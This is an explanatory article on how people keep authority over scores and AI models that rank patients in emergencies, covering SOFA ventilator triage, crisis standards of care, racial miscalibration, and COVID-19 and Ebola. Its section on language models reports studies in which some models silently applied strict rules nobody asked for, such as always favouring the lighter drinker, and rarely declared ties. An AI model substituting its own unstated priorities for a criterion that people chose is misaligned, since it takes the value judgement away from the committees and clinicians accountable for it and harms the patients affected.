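# Human oversight of AI recommendations in public-health emergencies

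## Background: how models enter emergency health decisions

Human oversight of AI recommendations in public-health emergencies means the arrangements by which people keep authority over computer systems that predict, rank or advise when care runs short. These systems range from simple sums that a nurse could work out by hand to software that learns its own weights from past records. Anyone from a doctor on a night shift to a health minister may oversee them.

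When a New York hospital has one free ventilator and four adults who need it, a triage officer, a senior doctor who has not met the patients, decides who gets it. Under the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), the officer uses each patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure from 0 to 24, to assign a colour. If the scores are 5, 5, 9 and 14, the two patients with a 5 are red, the highest priority. The patient with a 9 is yellow, and the patient with a 14 is blue, which means no ventilator while the shortage lasts. If there is no clinical reason to choose between the two red patients, the officer draws lots.

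This is triage, the choice of whom to treat first, or at all, when staff cannot treat everyone. The colour scheme is a ranking system, meaning any score, rule or model that puts people or groups in order for scarce care, tests or vaccines. The computer's part in the scene is small. A committee decided years earlier to aim to save the most lives and to count only short-term survival. The attending doctor supplied the data, and the officer made the decision. The guidelines are voluntary, so somebody also had to choose to use them.

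### From data to action

Six steps lie between a patient's blood test and a doctor's hand on the ventilator, and different people usually control them.

| Step | What happens | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff record test results, symptoms and case reports | Treating clinicians, laboratories, surveillance teams |
| Prediction | A score or model turns the data into an estimate of risk | The researchers or company that built it |
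| Ranking | A rule puts people or places in order | The body that wrote the protocol |
| Recommendation | Someone proposes what to do with the order | A triage team or an advisory committee |
| Decision | Someone with recognised authority accepts or rejects the proposal | A triage officer, hospital chief, health director or minister |
| Action | Staff give, withhold or withdraw the resource | Clinicians, hospitals, vaccination teams |

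One person can carry out several of these steps. New York's triage officer both assigns the colour, which is the recommendation, and makes the decision. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law separated the examination from both. The attending doctor examines the patient and sends the results to the officer, who decides from them alone. The process repeats at 48 and 120 hours, and every 48 hours after that, when formal assessments determine whether a patient keeps the ventilator. A patient who is not improving can lose it to a new patient with a red code. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, call the initial choice front-end triage and the later reassessment back-end triage.

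Turning predicted risks of death into a ranking of patients requires a value judgement. New York gives first priority to its red group, patients at moderate risk who will probably live with a ventilator and probably die without one. Patients in the gravest danger rank last, and patients who can manage without a ventilator leave the queue. A committee with a different allocation criterion (the aim that a ranking serves), such as helping the sickest first, could use the same predictions and reverse much of that order.

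Missing data can also distort the scores that triage officers receive. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, examined records from one New York hospital system from spring 2020 and found that about half of the daily SOFA scores lacked one of their six components. Like earlier simulations, theirs treated a missing component as normal, which may have made some patients look healthier than they were. A triage officer who sees only the total score cannot tell that a component is missing.

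### Bedside, institution and population

At the bedside, a clinician decides about one person or a handful. In a magazine article republished by the New York hospital system Montefiore (2020), Joseph Fins, chief of medical ethics at Weill Cornell Medical Center in Manhattan, described a doctor who turned to him during the spring 2020 surge with five patients, two intubation teams and very little time. The doctor was short of staff, a shortage that no ventilator protocol covered.

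An institution makes decisions about groups of patients. At one point the same hospital had three days of dialysis fluid left, because COVID-19 destroyed kidney function in far more patients than expected. The kidney doctors asked for advice on whether to give full dialysis to the patients most likely to survive, or weaker dialysis to more patients in the hope that supplies would arrive. Fins's team recommended the second option, as he recounts in *COVID-19 and Clinical Ethics* (2023).

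At the population level, governments and health agencies decide which districts get tests, who gets vaccinated first, and when schools close. These decisions rely heavily on predictions. Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2025), in *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?*, recall that the Imperial College London model's early figure of up to 2.2 million American deaths had already shaped policy by the time researchers revised such estimates downward. The figure was a scenario projection, an estimate of what would happen under stated assumptions, in this case that nobody would intervene. It was not a forecast of what would happen once governments acted.

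Information often fails to pass between these levels. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a 2021 National Academy of Medicine paper, describes a disconnect between "bedside and boardroom" in which senior leaders did not always know what choices their clinicians faced, and clinicians did not get adequate information about supplies.

### Four kinds of system

People call all of the systems in this field "algorithms," which hides differences that matter to anyone who has to check one.

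A fixed score adds up measurements using the same weights for every patient. SOFA is the standard example, and Walsh and colleagues note that almost all crisis protocols rely on it. A doctor with the laboratory results can recompute it by hand.

In a hand-written rule, experts specify how to rank patients, often using a fixed score. In the University of California's protocol, as Walsh and colleagues coded it for their simulation, kidney failure on dialysis adds two points to a patient's triage score and advanced cirrhosis adds four. Patients with more points get lower priority. Because the points are visible, anyone who thinks the two points are unfair to dialysis patients can object.

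A machine-learned predictor gets its weights from past data rather than from a committee. BlueDot, a Canadian company, ran a platform that combined machine learning with human analysts and searched news reports, airline ticketing data and reports of animal disease. The platform detected the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019, several days before the World Health Organization (WHO) announced it, and epidemiologists then checked the signal. Data are scarce or noisy in the first weeks of an epidemic, and Trump and colleagues warn that machine-learned models trained on such data can be biased, brittle and hard to interpret.

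A language model writes text in answer to a question. Akwagyiram (2026) reports in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* that WHO's regional office for Africa announced an early-warning platform in March 2026 with a chatbot that lets health officials ask about the data in plain language. He warns of hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent but false answer. An official cannot recompute the chatbot's answer the way a doctor recomputes a SOFA score, and can only check it against the underlying data.

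During COVID-19, the "algorithm" used at the bedside was usually a fixed score inside a hand-written rule. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) describes one such rule. Between May and July 2020, two hospitals where University of Miami doctors work calculated a daily priority score for all patients at risk of ventilator triage. They did this to test whether the policy, first drafted in 2014 during preparations for Ebola, was feasible. Machine learning may take over more of this work. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* recommends using it to build more accurate triage scores, provided hospitals watch closely for new inequities.

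### Crisis standards of care

Hospitals rank patients for ventilators under crisis standards of care, the rules that replace normal care when shortages make it impossible. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *Board of Health and Welfare adopts rule for timely activation* gives their goal as saving as many lives as possible. Planners describe a continuum with three levels of care. Conventional care is the usual kind. In contingency care, a hospital stretches its staff and supplies without much added risk. In crisis care, the shortage forces choices that endanger patients or staff. A lack of ventilators is plainly a crisis, but giving a nurse a few more patients than usual or shortening a dialysis session could count as either contingency or crisis care.

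Somebody therefore has to declare that the line has been crossed, and in September 2021 Idaho did so through a formal process. The state board had adopted a temporary rule creating an activation advisory committee, which could recommend activating the standards but not order it. After St. Luke's Health System asked for activation, Dave Jeppesen, the state health director, convened the committee on 15 September, and it recommended activation statewide. The next day, Jeppesen issued his decision to activate the standards (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, 2021). KIVI-TV, a local station, reported that even after activation, hospitals would apply the standards as needed and under their own policies.

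New York had the more detailed plan but never activated it, because the governor did not make the required declaration. Fins's team wrote 12 versions of a triage protocol, anticipating state guidance that the health department never issued. He speculates in *COVID-19 and Clinical Ethics* that this was because adding beds was politically easier than admitting a limit, and because there were doubts about whether SOFA suited the new disease.

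Other states were often no clearer about who should act. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) examined 31 state crisis plans and found clear triggers and lines of responsibility in 16. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states. Before Idaho acted, only Arizona and New Mexico had made a formal declaration that allowed ventilator triage, and apparently no hospital in either state carried it out. Some places in obvious crisis never received a declaration.

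### Triage teams, and what happened without them

Most plans give the ranking to a triage team. The University of Pittsburgh (2020) published a model policy in which each hospital names an acute-care physician as triage officer, supported by a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. The doctors treating a patient take no part in the triage decision. This is meant to keep the decision objective, avoid a conflict between their loyalty to one patient and their duty to all patients, and spare them the distress of choosing. The triage officer also helps tell families about the decision and takes part in their appeals. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* describes how doctors and bioethicists in San Diego County concluded by mid-March 2020 that practical federal guidance was unlikely to come and began creating their own triage teams.

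In April 2022, the *Crisis Standards of Care Brief* from ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's preparedness information service, reported that hospitals had "rarely utilized" triage teams during COVID-19 because they had no systematic need to triage ventilators. Clinicians had nonetheless rationed frequently at the bedside. Those decisions were ad hoc, did not seem large enough to call in a team, and "were not necessarily the best decisions that could have been made".

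The brief relies on anecdotal evidence, and nobody has a count, but other work suggests the same. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* covers 22 midwestern hospitals over two years of the pandemic, none of which activated a crisis protocol or ran out of ventilators. A Minnesota clinician in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* said that almost nobody had been in an official crisis, "but we've been in crisis". Walsh and colleagues do cite one case of actual ventilator rationing, in New York City in spring 2020, which followed the state's guidelines.

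*Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports that doctors said in confidence that they had withheld ventilators from patients who would have received them in normal times. Some relied on early figures that overstated how many older patients would die. Some called treatment medically futile, meaning that it could not help, when the real reason was scarcity. One clinician was about to ration ventilators, unaware that the state had just delivered several to the hospital, but was warned in time. Human judgement failed here in much the same way as a bad model does, because it relied on outdated data and nobody checked it.

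ASPR TRACIE recommended a less elaborate arrangement than a triage team. A clinician who faces a rationing choice outside usual practice, with no hospital policy to follow, should call an experienced colleague. The two agree on a plan, the clinician writes it in the patient's record, and the colleague reports at least daily to the hospital's incident commander, so that the people who can move supplies learn of shortages at the bedside. In its brief, ASPR TRACIE called this help from a colleague "clinical decision support". Elsewhere the phrase usually means software that informs a person who remains free to decide otherwise, and it has that meaning in the rest of this subject.

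### The two emergencies

WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and Trump and colleagues put the number of deaths at more than 10 million by June 2024. Most of the evidence on ranking systems in emergencies comes from the pandemic's first two years, and much of that from American hospitals.

The other emergency, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is still going on. On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May the national laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus, and the health ministry declared the country's 17th Ebola outbreak, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Two days later WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) announced an international public-health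 emergency, one level below a pandemic emergency, and noted that no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species.

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the official count at 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths as of 2 December 2026, across 69 health zones in eight provinces. Only the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 was larger. Any projection of the outbreak's course starts from these counts, but the true toll may be higher. A Reuters analysis of satellite images, reported in The Straits Times' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*, found that deaths in two of the worst-hit areas may be largely underestimated.

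The shortages differ from New York's. By mid-November the response had close to 2,000 treatment beds, and centres in Bunia, one of the larger early epicentres, reported low occupancy. Yet only 15% of new cases came from contacts the authorities already knew about, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths were happening in the community, as a joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) acknowledged. Most of the hard choices are at the population level: where to send contact tracers, which areas are safe to enter, and how to test and share out candidate vaccines. Richard Hatchett, head of the vaccine funder the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, told Akwagyiram that responders were using AI tools to see where cases occur and how they overlap with conflict areas. Authority over these choices is also spread widely.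 The Congolese government leads, Africa CDC and WHO jointly run the continental support team, and nearly 100 partner organisations work in the affected areas.

Both emergencies raise the same questions. Whose survival counts in a ranking, and for how long? Will a model built for one disease or population work on another? Who may set the criterion, and who may switch the system off? Can a board approve a rule once without reviewing the individual cases? When do human reviewers catch a machine's errors, and when do they accept them or add new ones? What do committee members need to know about a projection before they vote on it, and what should they tell the public? If the ranking is wrong, who is accountable, and how far do their legal duties still apply in an emergency?

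## What a ranking of patients assumes

Every ranking of patients combines a prediction with a value judgement, and people often fail to separate the two when they argue about triage. The value judgement is easier to see in an example where nobody disputes the predictions.

### Three patients and one ventilator

Three patients need the same ventilator. A model that everyone trusts has estimated each patient's chance of survival with and without it, and how many years each would live after surviving. Subtracting the chance without the ventilator from the chance with it gives the added chance of survival. Multiplying that by the years left gives the added life-years.

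| Patient | Survival with ventilator | Survival without | Years left | Added survival | Added life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 10 | 30 points | 3 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 15 | 50 points | 7.5 |
| C | 35% | 5% | 50 | 30 points | 15 |

A hospital that gives the ventilator to the patient most likely to survive on it picks A. If it chooses the patient whose chance of survival the ventilator would raise most, it picks B. If it chooses the patient who would gain the most life-years from the ventilator, it picks C.

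Two other allocation criteria make less use of the figures. A lottery doesn't use them and gives each patient one chance in three, because each has an equal claim to live. Giving priority to the worst off means choosing C if "worst off" means most likely to die without help. It could also mean the patient in the most pain or the one who has lived the fewest years, and the model has estimated neither.

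To compare the consequences, suppose that 100 hospitals each face the same three patients.

| Allocation criterion | Who gets the ventilator | Survivors among 300 patients | Total years of life ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest survival with treatment | A | 95 | 1,200 |
| Most added survival | B | 115 | 1,650 |
| Most added life-years | C | 95 | 2,400 |
| Worst off first | C | 95 | 2,400 |
| Lottery | Any of the three | About 102 | 1,750 |

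Giving the ventilator to A, the patient with the best chance, saves fewer people on average than drawing lots, because A has an even chance of surviving without it and the other two have almost none. Treating those most likely to survive is the same as saving the most lives only when everyone who goes without the ventilator dies.

C ranks first under both the life-years criterion and priority to the worst off, but for different reasons. If C had 10 years left instead of 50, the added life-years would fall to 3 and the ventilator would go to B under the life-years criterion, though C would still be the worst off. Even with 50 years left, C ranks first on life-years only if the committee counts more than 25 of them, since 30% of 25 years is 7.5, which equals B's total. A committee that counts only short-term survival, as New York's did, does not have to decide how many of those years to count.

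Ethicists have a longer list of criteria. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, group them under four principles: maximise benefits, treat people equally, give priority to the worst off, and reward people's usefulness to others. They asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine sitting on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients. Each respondent saw ten pairs of patients, whose age, chance of survival and six other attributes varied at random. In the last five pairs, respondents could also leave the choice to chance.

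Patients' chance of survival and age affected respondents' choices most. Respondents chose a patient with an 80% chance of survival 29.9 percentage points more often than one with a 20% chance, and a 75-year-old 28.3 points less often than a 25-year-old. They chose patients with children 9.4 points more often and vaccinated patients 7.7 points more often. Neither disability nor already being on the ventilator made a significant difference.

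These answers do not follow a single rule. Asked to rate the fairness of procedures from 1 to 6, respondents gave an average of 5.0 to treating those with the best chance of survival and 4.2 to treating the sickest first, though these two rules will often select different patients. They rated a lottery lowest, at 2.4, but chose it in 20.3% of the pairs where it was an option, and 61.6% of them chose it at least once. The survey also did not test the difference between A and B, because its patients had virtually no chance of survival without the ventilator. Its respondents came from an online panel and were not deciding about real patients, so it is better evidence of what people care about than of what they would accept in a hospital.

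### Is the criterion a technical matter?

The people who build a ranking system usually understand it best, and it can seem natural to let them choose its criterion as well. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Ranking patients depends on predicting who will live, and prediction is technical work.
2. Accurate predictions settle the order of the patients.
3. People with the relevant expertise should settle technical questions.

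From these it would follow that technical staff should choose the criterion.

The first premise is true, because nobody could estimate the chances of A, B and C without data and statistics. The third is reasonable, at least for questions such as which model to use and how to test it. The second premise fails in the example. Everyone there agrees on every figure, yet each patient comes first under some criterion, so better data would not settle who should come first.

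The argument works if the hospital has already decided to save as many lives as possible. A statistician can then show that B is the right answer, with 115 survivors against 95, and that a protocol that picks A contains a mistake, which technical staff are the right people to catch. But somebody else chose that aim, so the argument doesn't show that technical staff should choose it. They would also need to ask whether the hospital counts a life as saved when the patient survives to discharge, for a year, or for five.

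Another reply is that the choice of criteria hardly matters in practice. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* partly tests this with a simulation in which there is one ventilator for every two patients. Overall survival was 36.3% with a lottery, 38.0% with a ranking by SOFA score and 39.2% with a ranking by age. Without a shortage it would have been 72.6%. Ranking by age saved about 29 more lives per 1,000 patients than the lottery.

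The choice of protocol had a larger effect on who got the ventilators. Under the lottery, half of each racial group received one. Under the age-based protocol, 64.8% of Hispanic patients and 59.8% of Black patients did, compared with 46.6% of white patients. A technician who treated the choice between those two protocols as a question of accuracy would have greatly affected each racial group's chance of getting a ventilator without noticing.

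### From SOFA score to priority group

A European working group developed the SOFA score in 1994 to describe organ failure in intensive-care patients with sepsis, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. The score gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, and kidneys. Clinicians use the worst values from the previous 24 hours. Researchers later used the total to predict death, and 20 of 26 ventilator policies in one COVID-19 survey relied on it.

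To turn the score into a ranking, protocol writers cut the scale into groups. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three systems that many other states and hospitals imitated.

| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
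| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

A patient with an organ-failure score of 7 is in the first group in New York and Maryland but the second in Pennsylvania. A patient with a score of 12 is in the last group in New York and Pennsylvania but ahead of the sickest patients in Maryland. The committees disagreed about how much extra risk justifies moving a person down the queue, which is a question that calculation can't settle.

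The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lower the priority of patients who have serious long-term illnesses, because their goal is longer-term survival as well as survival in hospital. This moves them partway from B's criterion towards C's, within limits that disability-rights law sets.

Most protocols also need more than SOFA's single score per patient, because the survival added by treatment depends on both the chance of surviving with it and the chance without it. A rule that favours low scores could pick patient A over patient B even if B would gain more from treatment. Protocols reduce this problem by ranking only patients who meet the usual criteria for intensive care, and New York's excludes those who can manage without a ventilator. Neither step estimates how much a particular patient would gain.

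The groups can also be too broad to separate most patients. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* found that 77% of episodes of life support in the St. Louis hospitals it studied began with a score of 7 or below, which would place the patient in New York's first group. Fewer than 2% began with a score above 11. In a severe shortage, most patients who needed a ventilator would have had the same priority, and hospitals following New York's rules would have chosen among them by lottery, the state's tie-breaker.

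### How well SOFA predicted death in COVID-19

Researchers usually use the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well a score ranks patients. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, studied patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who had received oxygen for at least four hours before doctors put them on a ventilator. The start of ventilation is close to the moment when a triage officer would need the score. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* gives the score's AUC for predicting death in that study as 0.59.

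The figures in ContagionLive's *SOFA score insufficient for predicting COVID-19 mortality before intubation* suggest why the score's accuracy was so low. Of the 675 patients with enough data, about 60% died or went to hospice care. Their lungs were failing, but most had little wrong with their other organs yet, with 72% scoring 0 or 1 for the kidneys and 95% for the heart and circulation. The score adds up six kinds of organ failure, so it could do little to distinguish patients who nearly all had the same kind. Age alone predicted death significantly better than the SOFA score did.

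A larger study, *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, reached a similar result with 7,660 patients, selected so that 90% had tested positive for COVID-19, as in a severe surge. SOFA's AUC was 0.61 in the Chicago-area hospitals and 0.54 in the St. Louis group. Sorting the St. Louis patients into New York's three groups reduced the AUC to 0.51, barely better than chance.

The study also checked calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of death will die. The SOFA-based model predicted that 13% of St. Louis patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for those over 80, and 31% died. Under a SOFA-only protocol, a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with equal scores would have had equal priority, although the protocol's stated purpose was to save the most lives.

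Adding age raised the AUC in St. Louis to 0.62, which is still weak, and largely corrected the calibration. In the combined score, each decade of life counted as much as 2.6 SOFA points. That score uses age only to predict survival, because older patients die more often in intensive care. In the three-patient example, counting C's 50 remaining years is a value judgment. A committee can accept age as evidence about survival and still refuse to give young people priority for having more years ahead. Many states instead dropped age altogether after federal civil-rights guidance, even though health agencies used age to rank people for COVID-19 vaccines and antivirals.

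*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a stronger result than other studies, with an AUC of 0.883 among 320 patients with severe respiratory distress at Henry Ford Hospital in 2020. Everyone with a score below 2 survived, and everyone with a score above 11 died. But only 111 of these patients went on a ventilator, so the sample probably held a wider mix of mild and grave cases, which any score separates more easily. The weaker results are a better guide for a triage officer, who has to choose among patients who all need a ventilator.

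### Black and white patients with the same score

A score can also be wrong by different amounts for different groups. Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 stays by 95,549 patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black patients accounted for 16,688 of the stays. Under each set of cut-offs, the researchers compared how many Black and white patients in the same priority group died.

Black patients in the first group died less often than white patients in it. The death rates were 2.7% versus 3.8% under Pennsylvania's cut-offs, 4.0% versus 5.1% under New York's, and 4.6% versus 5.7% under Maryland's. SOFA therefore overestimated Black patients' risk relative to white patients'. Some Black patients just outside the first group were as likely to survive as white patients inside it.

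To count the stays in which Black patients were wrongly given lower priority, the researchers raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to make the death rates match. In a severe shortage, when only the first group gets treatment, Pennsylvania's rule would have made this error in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of the total. New York's figure was 9.0% and Maryland's 6.5%. In a mild shortage, Pennsylvania's rule would have made the error in only 379 stays, but that was more than half of the 669 in which it would have turned a Black patient away.

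The kidney component seems to be part of the cause. It relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Black patients have higher average levels than white patients with the same kidney function. Among patients with the same kidney score, Black patients were less likely to die than white patients. The overall difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and they could not say what caused it.

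These patients fell ill years before COVID-19, and Miller and colleagues warned that the result might not carry over. Later data suggest that it did, at least in part. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, SOFA predicted that 23.6% of life-support episodes among Black patients in the Chicago area would end in death, but 20.5% did. For white patients, it predicted 22.9%, but the actual figure was 25.9%. The errors in St. Louis were smaller but in the same directions. Adding age reduced the overestimate for Black patients but did not remove it.

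*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other intensive-care scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, most notably among Black and Hispanic patients. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* reports that this earlier study included 166,751 people, all from before COVID-19.

*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* followed 1,127 patients at the University of Miami hospitals and found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority score. Miller and colleagues point out that this study compared priorities but not survival. In their own data, an auditor who looked only at the scores would have found almost nothing wrong. The median SOFA score was 4 for both Black and white patients, and Pennsylvania's first group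 included 66.9% of Black patients' stays and 68.0% of white patients'.

Even comparisons of scores give conflicting results. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that, among 2,320 COVID-19 patients in the Yale New Haven system, Black patients had greater odds of a SOFA score of 6 or more. In one Boston-area health system, *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* found a significant difference in the share of Black patients in the lowest priority group. In its simulation, excess deaths were significantly higher among Black patients at some cut-offs but not at others. Staff had collected the data during a surge without quality control, and the sample was probably too small to detect every real difference.

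Correcting the score also involves a value judgement. Separate cut-offs by race would correct for the score's miscalibration, but a hospital would then be openly ranking people by race. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* rules this out on practical, political and legal grounds and recommends repairing the underlying score. Miller and colleagues also describe reserve systems, which set aside some of the supply for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each category. A reserve addresses some communities' greater underlying need for intensive care, which even a perfectly calibrated score would miss.

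### The case for a crude published score

Defenders of SOFA start by comparing it with the ad hoc bedside rationing of the COVID-19 years. Under a published score, a patient's place in the queue does not depend on which doctor is on duty or how hard that doctor argues.

Simplicity matters too. According to *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, SOFA adds up six components, while APACHE IVa, a more accurate general score, uses 145 variables. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* reports no known case of a hospital using one of the newer, more complicated models to ration life support. It predicts that health agencies will avoid such models until people understand and trust them better.

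Publishing a protocol also lets outsiders find its errors. Because the cut-offs were in print, Miller's team could count the Black patients whom each protocol would have wronged. Nobody can do this for choices that clinicians made alone and never recorded.

But a published score repeats its mistake in every hospital that adopts it, while the errors of separate doctors may at least go in different directions. SOFA's advantage in lives saved is also small. In the ventilator simulation, it saved fewer than two more patients per 100 than a lottery did. The defence therefore gives good reasons to have a fixed public rule but much weaker reasons to choose SOFA, since a lottery or a sum of SOFA and age can be just as public.

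### Language models and unstated priorities

A language model can rank patients even if no one has written down a criterion. Three 2026 studies tested how such models choose. The experiments took place outside any public-health emergency and did not affect any patient's care.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all several generations old by late 2026. Each question described two patients who needed one kidney and gave their ages, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers put 14 such choices to each model 60 times.

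When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly made the same choice as the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. But the models' answers were much more uniform. People chose against the majority in 17.31% of their answers, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the eight models with a reported figure.

A second experiment compared eight patient profiles in all 28 possible pairs, with 289 people and 30 runs of each model. People generally put age before drinking, but would still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. In effect, each of these models applied a strict rule that nobody had asked for, and a hospital that switched from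 a DeepSeek model to Gemini or Llama would have changed its allocation criterion from age to drinking.

The researchers also gave the models the option of flipping a coin. The models seldom took it, and rewording the option, for instance to say both patients deserved the kidney, made little difference for most of them. Under New York's protocol, using a lottery means treating two patients' claims as equal. A model that almost never declares a tie would decide many of those cases by a small preference of its own instead.

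Training on human answers helped in part. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of the choices to 77%, about as well as a simple decision tree. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

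Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with a crowd, even though any single person would also be more uniform than a crowd. They argue that a hospital would put its questions to the same model repeatedly, so patients would face that model's spread of answers. That is true, but uniformity cannot be the whole objection, because a SOFA protocol is also perfectly uniform. The difference is that a committee chose and published the protocol's priorities. The study is also limited because its scenarios leave out medical compatibility and the rules of real kidney allocation, and its human respondents came mainly from Western, educated and wealthy populations.

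Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated a model's prediction from its values. They started from an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, failed to send more than half of the emergency cases to an emergency department. They wanted to know whether such a system fails to recognise emergencies, or recognises them but sets the threshold for referral too high.

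The study tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three levels of reasoning each, for 18 configurations in total. The main analysis used 576 written cases, of which 64 were clear emergencies. For each case, the study asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should seek it. It then repeated the second question, this time stating how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone needlessly.

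The link between the two answers is a threshold. A decision-maker who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency).

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is a 1/11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A patient with a predicted 20% chance of an emergency should go to hospital under the first assumption and stay at home under the second.

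The four main models were good at telling emergencies from other cases, with AUCs between 0.95 and 0.99. ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies and made needless referrals in about 10% of the other cases. Without any instruction about how bad each error was, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and made needless referrals in 12% to 28% of the other cases. Telling GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Most of ChatGPT Health's failure therefore came from how it weighed the two errors, which is further evidence that accurate predictions don't settle the decision.

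In a larger set of 1,248 cases, the default weighting varied between models and even between reasoning levels of the same model, so clinicians could not easily have guessed it. Stating the priority usually moved the decisions in the right direction, but not always far enough. The Claude models' decisions shifted less than instructed, and those of some models with reasoning switched off hardly changed. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a modest sample of its own cases, decide how to weigh the errors, and use the results to set the threshold.

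The cases were invented, and the researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT Health itself, whose instructions and safeguards are secret. The service also caught fewer emergencies than its threshold alone would explain. And deciding whether one person should go to hospital is simpler than deciding which of three people gets a ventilator. To allocate the ventilator, a hospital would have to tell the model how to weigh survival, years of life and need, as well as two kinds of error.

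### Whether the order holds together

A ranking can also fail in a more basic way if the model's comparisons between patients contradict each other. The model might put Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carl, and Carl ahead of Ana. No order fits all three judgements, so a patient's place in the queue depends on how the software happens to resolve the contradiction.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for such circles in three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size. Given the records of two emergency patients from a Boston hospital, the models chose which one staff should see first. The 500 patients in the study make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers sampled 40% of the pairs and combined the answers into a single order. They did this twice, with a fresh sample each time.

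The coefficient of consistency measures how often a model's choices form circles, such as preferring patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. It is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Llama scored 0.90, DeepSeek 0.84 and Qwen 0.82. With 500 patients, those scores mean that about one in 40 groups of three was circular for Llama and about one in 22 for Qwen. Choosing by coin toss would make about one in four circular.

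The rank correlation between the two runs was about 0.90 for all three models, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. About 5% of patient pairs, or more than 6,000, therefore switched order between runs. Some of these switches occurred because the runs sampled different pairs, not because the models changed their answers.

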